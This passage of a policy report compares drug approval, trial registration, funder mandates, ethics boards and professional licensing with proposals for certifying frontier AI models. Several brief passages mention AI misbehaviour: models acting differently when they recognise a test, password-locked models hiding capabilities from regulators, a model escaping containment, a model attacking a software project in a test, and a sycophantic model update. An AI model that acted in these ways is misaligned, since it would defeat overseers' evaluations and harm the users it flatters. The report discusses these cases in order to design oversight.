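Delay is a separate harm, because patients can die waiting for a good drug. In 1973 the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell reported that, over the previous decade, nearly four times as many new medicines had become available exclusively in Britain as exclusively in the United States. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But doctors soon found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Practolol may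 still have helped heart patients, but an estimate of lives lost to delay is incomplete if it leaves out harms not yet discovered.

The American delay later disappeared, which shows that a strict approval system need not be slower than others. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA took a median of 303 days to complete its first review of a new drug between 2001 and 2010, compared with 366 days for the European regulator. Of the drugs both regulators approved, 64% reached the American market first.

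### What user fees changed

Much of the improvement followed a 1992 law under which drug companies pay the FDA fees and the FDA commits to review deadlines. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. *Certified Safe* reports that by 2024, fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety.

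Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the fee laws had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They compared this with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of 56,000 years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The benefit depends on how much better the new drugs were than existing treatments, which is hard to measure, but the estimated gains would still exceed the losses if the drugs were somewhat less effective than assumed.

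The deadlines may have made some reviews less careful. Also in 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the true figure could plausibly be between 1.3 and 28. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and difficult drugs may take longer to review. But reviewers close to a deadline had a reason to settle for less certainty. The Government Accountability Office reported that the overall withdrawal rate rose only slightly, from 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

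A drug company cannot choose its reviewer by paying the fees, and it pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. This makes the system more independent than one in which an AI developer hires its own auditor. Drug companies do influence the FDA's performance goals, which the agency negotiates with them before Congress renews the fees every five years. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that extra staff shortened reviews regardless of who funded the staff, so taxpayers could have paid for much of the same speed without giving companies a role in those negotiations.

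### Approving first and confirming later

In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS who had few treatments, the FDA also created a faster route to approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. Under "accelerated approval", a company can rely on an early sign that a drug is likely to help, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. It normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. People with AIDS and cancer have received some valuable drugs years earlier as a result.

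Once a company is selling the drug, however, it has much less reason to finish the confirmatory trials quickly. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 35 of the 104 applications with incomplete confirmatory trials had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with late trials.

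Even completed trials often fail to show a clinical benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved in this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. It based some conversions on further early signs, such as slower tumour growth, without proof that patients lived longer or felt better.

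Removing a drug can also take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit, but the company resisted and the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. By then Congress had given the FDA a simpler withdrawal procedure and the power to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. An AI regulator that let developers release a model first and finish the safety tests later would need similar powers from the start.

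### A reporting duty without fines

A 2007 law requires many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Companies and universities had often left unfavourable results unpublished. The law does not cover most registered studies, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists phase 1 drug trials and observational studies among the exceptions. Detailed regulations took another decade, and the first trials under them were due to report in January 2018.

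DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the registry in September 2019 and found that 1,722 of the 4,209 trials due to report had done so on time, or 40.9%. Including late reports, 63.8% had reported. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018. According to Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*, companies reported half of their trials on time, compared with 34% for universities and other non-industry sponsors and 31% for the US government.

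The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. DeVito and colleagues calculated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by then, but found no record of any fine. When they asked the FDA about this in 2018, an official replied that the agency's goal was voluntary compliance.

The FDA has since done a little more. It has sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. But in July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page still listed no fine against any of the eight recipients. In March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. The campaign group TranspariMED wrote in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that this was probably the first time most of the institutions had heard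 from the FDA about the duty to report results.

The FDA found that 29.6% of the trials it analysed in 2026 lacked results, compared with 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' study. This may be an improvement, but the FDA did not disclose which period it examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes. The new figure also doesn't show how many of the other trials reported on time.

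Companies complied much better when the trial supported a product that the FDA went on to approve. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, studied trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements, and for all 41 that came under them. Among the earlier trials, 29 had failed to show a clear benefit, and companies had left 10 of these unpublished and presented seven misleadingly. Six trials under the law also failed to show a clear benefit, and only one of them was unpublished or presented misleadingly. For high-risk heart devices, the share of trials with posted results rose from 15% to 84%, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*.

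These before-and-after comparisons may exaggerate the law's effect, because attitudes to openness were changing and medical journals had begun to require trial registration. Successful products also tend to come from experienced companies with compliance departments. But a company applying for approval must certify to the FDA that it has met the registry's requirements, just when it most needs the agency's trust. This probably explains part of the difference. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar argument about technology companies, which can treat fines as a routine expense but cannot easily budget for being kept off the market.

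### Proposals to approve AI models

Approval regulation for AI has prominent supporters. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style system in October 2026. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposed in its *AI Threat Prevention Act* that dangerous AI systems undergo independent safety tests before use or deployment. Dario Amodei's proposed agency would have a similar power to block a release.

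*Certified Safe* describes such a system in the most detail, though it borrows more from aircraft certification than from the FDA. A developer would first report its plans to train any model above a computing threshold, such as 10^26 operations. It would then need authorisation to begin training, based on its security, its timetable and the abilities it expected the model to have. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one.

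After training, the developer would run the experiments and argue that the model met every requirement. The regulator would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the experiments, and run secret ones of its own. If satisfied, it would issue a certificate stating who could use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. Inspections and incident reports would continue after release.

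The AI Now Institute draws lessons for AI regulation from the FDA but does not recommend copying it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy would work, partly because AI risks are so uncertain and so many companies can modify or build on one model.

A cancer trial can measure how long patients live, but there is no agreed equivalent for testing whether a general-purpose AI model is safe. *Certified Safe* rates listing the right requirements among the hardest problems, because nobody knows all the ways a model could cause harm, and most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that regulators tend to assume future disasters will be no worse than past ones.

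Supporters can reply that Congress gave the FDA its power before agreed measures existed. The 1938 law did not describe three phases of trials or specify endpoints. Government scientists, companies and universities developed much of modern trial practice afterwards, partly because companies needed evidence that the FDA would accept. An AI regulator could start with dangers that testers can already measure, such as the ability to break into a computer network. *Certified Safe* also suggests using structured safety arguments and, where a risk can't be quantified, reducing it as far as reasonably practicable.

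This reply works less well for loss of control. A drug trial that harms a few patients can reveal a danger before millions take the drug, but a single escaped model might cause a catastrophe. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which a drug cannot do. For this danger, a regulator would probably have to require strong containment and monitoring instead of relying on a passed test.

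**Models that change after release.** A drug's formula normally stays the same, while a developer may update a model many times a year. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. *Certified Safe* proposes that a developer tell the regulator about planned safety updates and be allowed to keep the model on the market while the regulator repeats some of the tests.

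Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a plan for future changes to the FDA along with the device, and then make those changes without a new application. It is hard to decide which changes to an AI model are small enough for this, because a little extra training can remove the model's safeguards. A sensible rule could let developers fix a vulnerability at once but require new tests before they give a model more autonomy or access.

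A dishonest developer could also show the regulator one model and sell another. *Certified Safe* cites research on "password-locked" models, which appear less capable until someone enters a password. The regulator would need a reliable way to check that the model it tested is the one in use.

**Dangers before sale.** Like other rules tied to sale, approval at release would not cover training or internal use, and it would come too late to stop the theft of a model's weights. The FDA faced a similar problem with thalidomide, which a company gave to thousands of patients as research without approval. The agency now controls human trials as well as sales. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI licensing law could similarly require a safety case before development begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing such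 controls gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval.

Before training, however, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. The FDA handles similar uncertainty about drugs by having trials start with a few people and low doses. An AI regulator could similarly authorise training in stages, with tests at each stage, and then allow limited internal use before wider use.

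In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally sceptical of new rules but finds it more practical to evaluate internal models before developers use them to build their successors. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough for that work. Under an approval law, a public authority could do both, but it would still have to discover secret use. *Certified Safe* describes covert internal deployment as one of the hardest problems and recommends strong protection for whistleblowers. A Volkswagen employee, for example, told regulators about the company's emissions-cheating software against supervisors' instructions.

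**The regulator's own experts.** A regulator without experts who can question a developer's experiments has to trust the developer's conclusions. The US aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other specialists. Governments struggle to recruit people with comparable expertise in AI. According to *Certified Safe*, only about 5% of Americans with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 9% of all doctorate holders.

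An AI regulator would need far fewer people than the FDA, which oversees about 30,000 medical products, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. It could hire academics for particular reviews and charge developers fees. It would also see confidential results from every developer, so it might notice problems that one company had missed. Britain's AISI shows that a government can recruit technical staff for this work.

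The regulator's workload could grow, though. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model with abilities typical of the 10^26 threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, could cost only $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have to review many more models or raise the threshold and risk missing dangerous ones.

### Could a review be fast enough?

Critics also expect approval to delay useful products and favour large companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm than delaying a medicine, because a model can help the whole economy. There is some support for the concern about smaller firms in a 1990 study by the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that the FDA's requirements had reduced research productivity much more at small drug companies than at large ones. The effect may be smaller for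 frontier AI if the threshold exempts all but the most expensive models.

Speed is a harder problem. A ten-month review delays a drug that may stay useful for decades, but a frontier developer might replace its model within six months, so an AI review would probably have to take weeks. The *Certified Safe* plan could make this possible, because the tests would be agreed during training and could start as soon as the model was ready. The regulator would also need permission to miss a deadline when a serious question remained, because some drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had safety problems.

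The federal government has so far avoided a formal system. In May 2026, Trump cancelled a draft order an hour before he was due to sign it, even though the vetting was voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. The order he signed in June was also voluntary, but the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI followed within weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval of AI, concluded that this informal practice was in some ways worse than such approval. The FDA has to judge a drug on specific technical grounds, under powers defined by Congress, and a company can challenge its decision, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back on sale.

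## Medicine's funders, journals, ethics boards and licensing bodies: which rules were followed

Medical journals, research funders, ethics boards and licensing boards each control something that researchers or doctors need: publication, money, permission to experiment on people, or the right to practise. Unlike the FDA, they cannot keep a drug off the market. Some of their rules have worked much better than others, and some of the differences are easy to explain.

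### Journals and trial registration

A drug company that runs five trials can publish only the two that went well. Researchers can also measure ten outcomes in a single trial and write up only the one that improved. Registration makes both practices easier to detect. Before recruiting patients, the researchers enter the trial in a public database and name its primary outcome, the result they will use to judge the treatment. Readers can compare this plan with the published paper.

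A 1997 American law required researchers to register clinical trials only if the trials ran under an FDA permit and tested treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, set a much broader rule. Its journals would not publish any trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 unless the researchers had registered it first. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

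Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the American registry before and after the September deadline. The total rose from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, a 73% increase. Universities, foundations and similar organisations had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October. Companies more than doubled their total, from 2,064 to 4,734.

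The journal editors caused most of the rise in registrations. Registrations of company studies that ran without an FDA permit rose from 77 to 1,348, though the 1997 law did not cover those studies. Public anger about hidden trial results, caused by scandals over drugs such as Vioxx, had been building for about a year, but registrations spiked in the weeks around the editors' deadline.

Some companies disclosed as little as they could. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 records for drug trials did not identify the drug, although by October only one of 184 left it out. The registry also let companies leave the primary outcome blank, and Novartis did so in 231 of the 239 records it added that summer. Readers of those records could not tell whether the researchers later switched outcomes.

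It is harder to show that registration made published results more honest. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two did. Only the later trials had been registered before publication, and all of them had been.

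In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a measure of heart health other than the main outcome, which supports the idea that registration caused the drop. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the 25 trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

But the editors' rule cannot have caused most of the change, because the change came first. Thirteen of the 25 later trials appeared before 2005, and only one of them showed a benefit. The registry also explains less of the change than it seems to, because 18 of the 25 trials had started receiving funding before it opened in 2000. Researchers registered those trials when they were already planned or running. Registration might have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have affected the original design.

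Ordinary heart care also improved around 2000, which left new treatments less room to do better, and the institute became more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, that later trials compared drugs with stronger alternatives, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. They acknowledge that their study cannot show causation. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but the size of its effect is unknown.

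Two decades later, journals that claim to follow the editors' rule still publish trials that break it. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 without properly registering them in advance. Journals eventually published 155 of them, and 96 of these appeared in journals that claimed to follow the rule. Only 24 of the 155 papers disclosed the problem. From 2021 The BMJ asked authors whether they had registered in advance, and 60 of the 72 late registrants who answered said incorrectly that they had.

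The BMJ's editors had already flagged these trials, so the figures don't show how common late registration is. The rule may still do some good. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* covered 149 published trials of COVID-19 treatments. Researchers had registered 69% of the trials in advance in journals that followed the rule, and 26% in journals that did not. But careful researchers may simply prefer stricter journals. The editors' committee cannot check whether journals apply its rule, and an author rejected by one journal can usually publish the paper in another within a year or so.

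Journals have as little influence over a frontier AI developer as conferences do. Drug companies want journal articles because doctors read them before prescribing, whereas a developer's customers can try the model themselves. Registration could still be useful. A developer that runs 40 safety tests and reports 25 has the same opportunity to select results as a drug company. If it had to file its planned tests and their pass marks with the EU AI Office beforehand, the office could see which tests it had left out of its report.

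### A funder's request, rule and sanction

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has tried three ways of getting the researchers it funds to put the resulting papers into PubMed Central, a free online archive. It first asked them to, then made it a condition of the grant, and then delayed money for those who had not complied.

| Stage | What NIH did | Share of papers in the archive |
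|---|---|---|
| From May 2005 | Asked researchers to deposit papers | 19% by the end of 2007 |
| From April 2008 | Required it, after Congress passed a law | About 56% in the first five months; 70% by the end of 2009; 75% in 2012 |
| From July 2013 | Delayed the next year's money until papers complied | 82% by April 2014 |

The request had very little effect. *Open access*, an article giving a commercial publisher's view, reports that in the first eight months authors deposited only 1,636 of about 43,000 eligible papers, or less than 4%. Journals automatically deposited another 5,400, bringing the total to roughly 15%. The board of the National Library of Medicine, which runs the archive, noted that most researchers seemed to know about the policy and that the system was fairly easy to use. It concluded that the policy would fail unless deposit became compulsory. In a survey that *Open access*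 cites, a fifth of authors said they had meant to submit a paper but had not got around to it.

The requirement made a large difference within months. NIH (2009) estimated that the share rose from 19% to 56% between April and August 2008. *Open Access Mandates* (Poynder, 2012) draws on official documents for a slightly lower figure of 49% at the end of that year, and for the later figures of 70% and 75%. As a simple check, from May 2008 anyone who cited such a paper in a grant application or progress report had to include its reference number, which showed that the paper was in the archive or on its way there.

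Before 2013, NIH sent letters to researchers it found out of compliance with its public access policy, but it told Poynder that it kept no statistics on enforcement. Compliance had nearly stopped rising by then. NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) announced a new sanction. NIH grants typically last several years, but the money comes a year at a time. If a progress report listed a paper that did not comply, the system would automatically email the researcher, and NIH would delay the next year's money until the researcher fixed the problem or gave a good explanation.

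Researchers reacted before the sanction took effect. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reports that they approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive in May 2013, about twice the 2011–12 monthly average of 5,100. Many were probably clearing a backlog. But the monthly average for 2014 was 7,057, 37% higher than in 2012, based on figures in *Public Funding and Open Access to Research*. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014) reports that compliance rose from 75% to 82%.

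The sanction therefore added only seven percentage points, compared with about 50 for the requirement. That comparison slightly understates the sanction's effect, because the people who would comply easily had already done so. The sanction brought in more than a quarter of the papers still missing in 2012. A sanction also worked at Britain's Wellcome Trust, which had made deposit compulsory in 2006 but was getting only 55% of papers in March 2012. The Trust then began to withhold payments, and compliance reached 69% two years later. It had withheld only 63 payments in the preceding year.

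None of these comparisons has a proper control group, and publishers were making compliance easier throughout. In a comment on Poynder's article, a director at the publisher Elsevier estimated that more than 60% of the manuscripts in the archive came from journals whose publishers deposit papers for their authors. Other funders offer a rough comparison. According to infoDOCKET's *New Research Do Authors Comply When Funders Enforce Open Access to Research* (2018), a 2018 analysis of 1.3 million papers supported by 12 funders found that about two-thirds were free to read, compared with around 90% of those funded by NIH or Wellcome. Canada's main health funder reached only 55% in 2016. *Top health research funders' guidance on selecting journals for funded research* reports that the funders with low rates enforced their rules less and gave researchers less help in following them.

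The system was cheap to run. NIH's *Plan for Increasing Access to Scientific Publications and Digital Scientific Data* (2015) puts its cost at $4.0–4.5 million a year, which works out at about $50–56 for each of the roughly 80,000 papers NIH funds annually. *NIH Public Access Policy Mandating Zero Embargo Now in Effect* (Petty, 2025) explains that in July 2025 NIH ended the delay of up to 12 months that publishers could previously insist on.

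NIH succeeded in getting researchers to upload their papers, while the FDA largely failed to get missing trial results reported, even though it could impose heavy fines. To impose a fine, an official has to open a case, whereas NIH only had to delay money that the researcher was expecting. But uploading a paper takes a few minutes and costs the researcher almost nothing. A rule that cost an AI developer a month's sales would meet far more resistance, so NIH's compliance rates are a poor guide to how many AI companies would obey such a rule.

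No funder has this kind of power over a frontier developer, because charities and research agencies give developers too little money. Suppliers of computing power come closest. Anthropic could not easily replace Amazon's data centres, and Amazon could in principle require published safety tests before supplying each new block of computing power. But Amazon owns part of Anthropic and earns more when Anthropic grows, so it has much less reason than NIH to withhold resources.

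### Ethics boards and the research they do not cover

Ethics boards review research on people before it starts. American boards must have at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone from outside the institution. They can refuse approval, demand changes such as a clearer consent form, or stop a study already under way.

Scandals led to mandatory ethics review of medical research in the United States. In 1966 the Harvard doctor Henry Beecher described 22 studies in which researchers had endangered patients, often without their knowledge. The same year, the US Public Health Service began to require that researchers' colleagues review the studies it funded. But since 1932 the service's own researchers had been observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis, and they withheld penicillin after it became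 the standard treatment. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress required institutions that received federal money for research on people to have review boards.

A university that neglects its duties can lose its federal research funding. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. A federal office found serious failings in the university's ethics reviews and suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The suspension affected hundreds of researchers uninvolved in the study, which gave every department a reason to care about the quality of the ethics boards.

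Nobody has measured well how much harm ethics boards prevent. When Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards in 2011, they found plenty of evidence that boards differed, but hardly any on whether they protected participants. Studies as bad as Tuskegee have become much rarer in the United States, but the boards may not be the reason, because attitudes, journals and courts have changed too. A randomised comparison would settle the question, but it would require some people to take part in research that no board had reviewed.

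The burden of ethics review is easier to see. In 2006, Green and colleagues reported submitting one low-risk study to the ethics boards of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The boards cannot all have been right, and most of the effort did not make the study safer. Since 2020, US rules have required most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single board.

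Privately funded research can escape the system altogether. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw without their knowledge. It showed some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones to test whether this would affect the mood of what they wrote, and found a very small effect. Two of the study's three authors had links to Cornell University, but Cornell's ethics board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the university's researchers saw only the results.

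The study caused a public outcry when it appeared in 2014. The journal published an expression of concern about consent, but noted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules. The outcry led Facebook to set up an internal review process, but its own staff ran the reviews, and no outsider could suspend its research as the government had done at Johns Hopkins. A legislature could close this gap by applying the federal rules to private companies. Maryland has required all research on people in the state to follow those rules since 2002, whoever pays for it.

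AI developers constantly run similar experiments by giving different users different versions of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes in ways that could harm people in distress. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. An ethics board might have asked how the update would affect vulnerable people, but OpenAI did not need a board's approval.

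Even a compulsory board would miss the largest dangers. Under the federal rules, boards should consider risks to the people in a study but not the long-term effects of applying its findings. A board could therefore approve the training of a model that might help someone make a weapon, as long as the developer properly treated the people who rated the model's answers.

Ethics boards have also struggled to recognise who the participants are in computer research. Around 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether they would notice. The university's board judged that this was not research on people. The maintainers disagreed, and in 2021 they banned the whole university from contributing. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project during AISI's test in July 2026, the project's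 maintainer was in much the same position as the Linux maintainers.

Stanford University has tried a wider kind of review. From 2020 one of its AI institutes released certain grants only after the researchers had described their project's risks to society and discussed with a panel how to reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58% of the researchers they surveyed said this had influenced their project's design. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but nobody has shown as good a result for the impact statements that NeurIPS required. Stanford's panel reviews a project before the work starts, and the researchers can't get the grant without that review.

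### Asilomar and the rules on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, their colleagues did.

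About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to risk. Harmless experiments could be done in an ordinary laboratory, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few would have to wait.

NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, although they were not law. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used altered genes to try to treat two patients in Italy and Israel, without the approval he needed from his university. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division, so other researchers could see that going abroad had not protected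 him.

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, and Congress considered several bills to cover such companies but passed none. Most companies complied anyway, partly to avoid a law and partly because ignoring the accepted precautions would have made an accident much harder to defend in court. Some local governments went further, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in 1977 made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, whether or not it had public funding.

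NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 as experiments continued without harm. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop and that a funder can enforce precautions. It is weaker evidence that the precautions prevented a disaster, because the original danger may have been very small.

The biologists' pause of 1974 would also be hard to repeat with frontier AI. Those biologists mostly worked at universities on public money, and few stood to lose much money by waiting a year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading developer announced a pause. A developer that stopped alone would have lost customers to its rivals, and no funder could make the others stop.

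### The pause on risky virus research

In 2011 two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, showed they could alter the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed between ferrets through the air. Such work might help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but an altered virus that escaped could start a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped these experiments for about a year from January 2012.

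The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories that handled dangerous microbes. It stopped new funding for work that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause. NIH identified 21 affected projects and later let ten of them continue, some because the researchers were looking for vaccines or treatments. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

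The pause clearly changed what some laboratories did, because NIH had already agreed to pay for the work they paused. It therefore had influence at the deepest level, on what researchers create. But the government could only ask privately funded scientists to join, and nobody kept a public list of their experiments, so it is impossible to know how many joined.

A dispute in 2022 showed how uncertain the boundary was. Boston University researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant of the coronavirus with an earlier strain, and the combined virus killed eight of ten infected mice in one experiment. NIH said the university should have consulted it first. The university replied that NIH had not directly funded the experiments and that local safety committees had approved them. The combined virus killed fewer mice than the earlier strain did, so the work may have been less dangerous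 than the headlines suggested. Still, the government learned about it only when the researchers posted their paper.

An executive order of May 2025 told officials to draw up a strategy for privately funded work of this kind and to propose legislation where they lacked authority. It also called for wider screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is a sensible way to reach private laboratories because they have to buy their DNA from suppliers. Frontier developers similarly need advanced chips and large data centres whoever funds their research, so conditions on chips and data centres would reach them where conditions on public grants would not.

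### What medical boards do

American states license doctors through medical boards. To get a licence, a doctor must earn a medical degree, pass several exams and complete at least a year of supervised training. The board can later reprimand or fine the doctor, restrict their practice, or suspend or revoke the licence.

Medical boards seldom use their strongest powers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted serious actions, such as license suspensions and revocations, between 2019 and 2021. Even Michigan's board, the strictest, took only 1.74 a year for every 1,000 doctors, and the rate in the most lenient states was several times lower. Michigan's doctors are unlikely to behave several times worse than doctors in those states, so the boards must account for much of the difference.

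State boards miss many cases that deserve attention, which makes a low rate less convincing as evidence that strict entry requirements and the threat of losing a licence keep most doctors honest. An earlier Public Citizen study found that hospitals reported restricting or removing the privileges of 10,672 doctors between 1990 and 2009, usually because of concerns about their competence or conduct. State boards had taken no action against 5,887 of them, or 55%. Hospitals can make mistakes, and some of the doctors may have changed their ways, but that is unlikely to explain all of these cases.

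Supporters of licensing AI engineers hope a license would help engineers refuse an employer's orders, as they say it helps doctors. Strümke and colleagues admit that medicine's system is not foolproof. Executions are a hard test of it, because the American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to take part, while many states want a doctor present.

In February 2006 a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales by lethal injection if an anaesthetist made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed but withdrew hours before the execution, saying it would be unethical to intervene if he woke. The state could not find a replacement in time and postponed the execution. California has not executed anyone since, mostly because of court cases and politics.

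North Carolina's medical board announced in 2007 that it might discipline doctors who took part in executions. The state's prison department sued, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board could not punish doctors for something state law required. Doctors have continued to attend executions elsewhere. A professional code can help people refuse, but a board can't enforce it if the legislature sides with the employer.

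AI engineers have no equivalent of a state medical board. Strümke and colleagues warn that several organisations could publish competing codes for AI, and that large technology companies could support the one that suited them. Medicine avoids much of this problem because doctors answer to the board of the state where they practise and cannot choose a more lenient code.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

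In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He later said that a second woman was pregnant, and a third child was born in 2019. The parents had safer ways to avoid passing on the virus, and nobody knew what else the edits might do to the children.

Almost every kind of restraint short of criminal law had failed to stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had agreed that it would be irresponsible to do so until the method was safe and society broadly accepted it. Chinese rules from 2003 prohibited it but carried no serious penalty. He was on unpaid leave from his university and had raised the money himself, so no public funder could stop him. According to the Chinese authorities, he forged the approval of an ethics board. Several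 American scientists knew about his plans and some urged him not to go ahead, but none of them told the public.

Trial registration did help to expose He Jiankui. A journalist at MIT Technology Review found his study in China's registry and published the story before his planned announcement. But he had registered the study only on 8 November 2018, long after the pregnancies had begun. The journal editors had tried to prevent such late registration. If he had registered before creating the embryos, someone might have been able to intervene.

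In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Creating gene-edited babies was not a specific crime in China, so prosecutors used a law against practising medicine without a licence. He was a physicist by training and had never been a doctor. The licensing law did not stop him, but it let the state punish him afterwards. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

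The prison sentence has probably made other scientists more cautious, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. But it came too late for the three children, who will live with the edits and could pass them on. By contrast, neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 provides a criminal penalty for an executive who decides to train or release a dangerous model, and the company's shareholders ultimately pay any fine.
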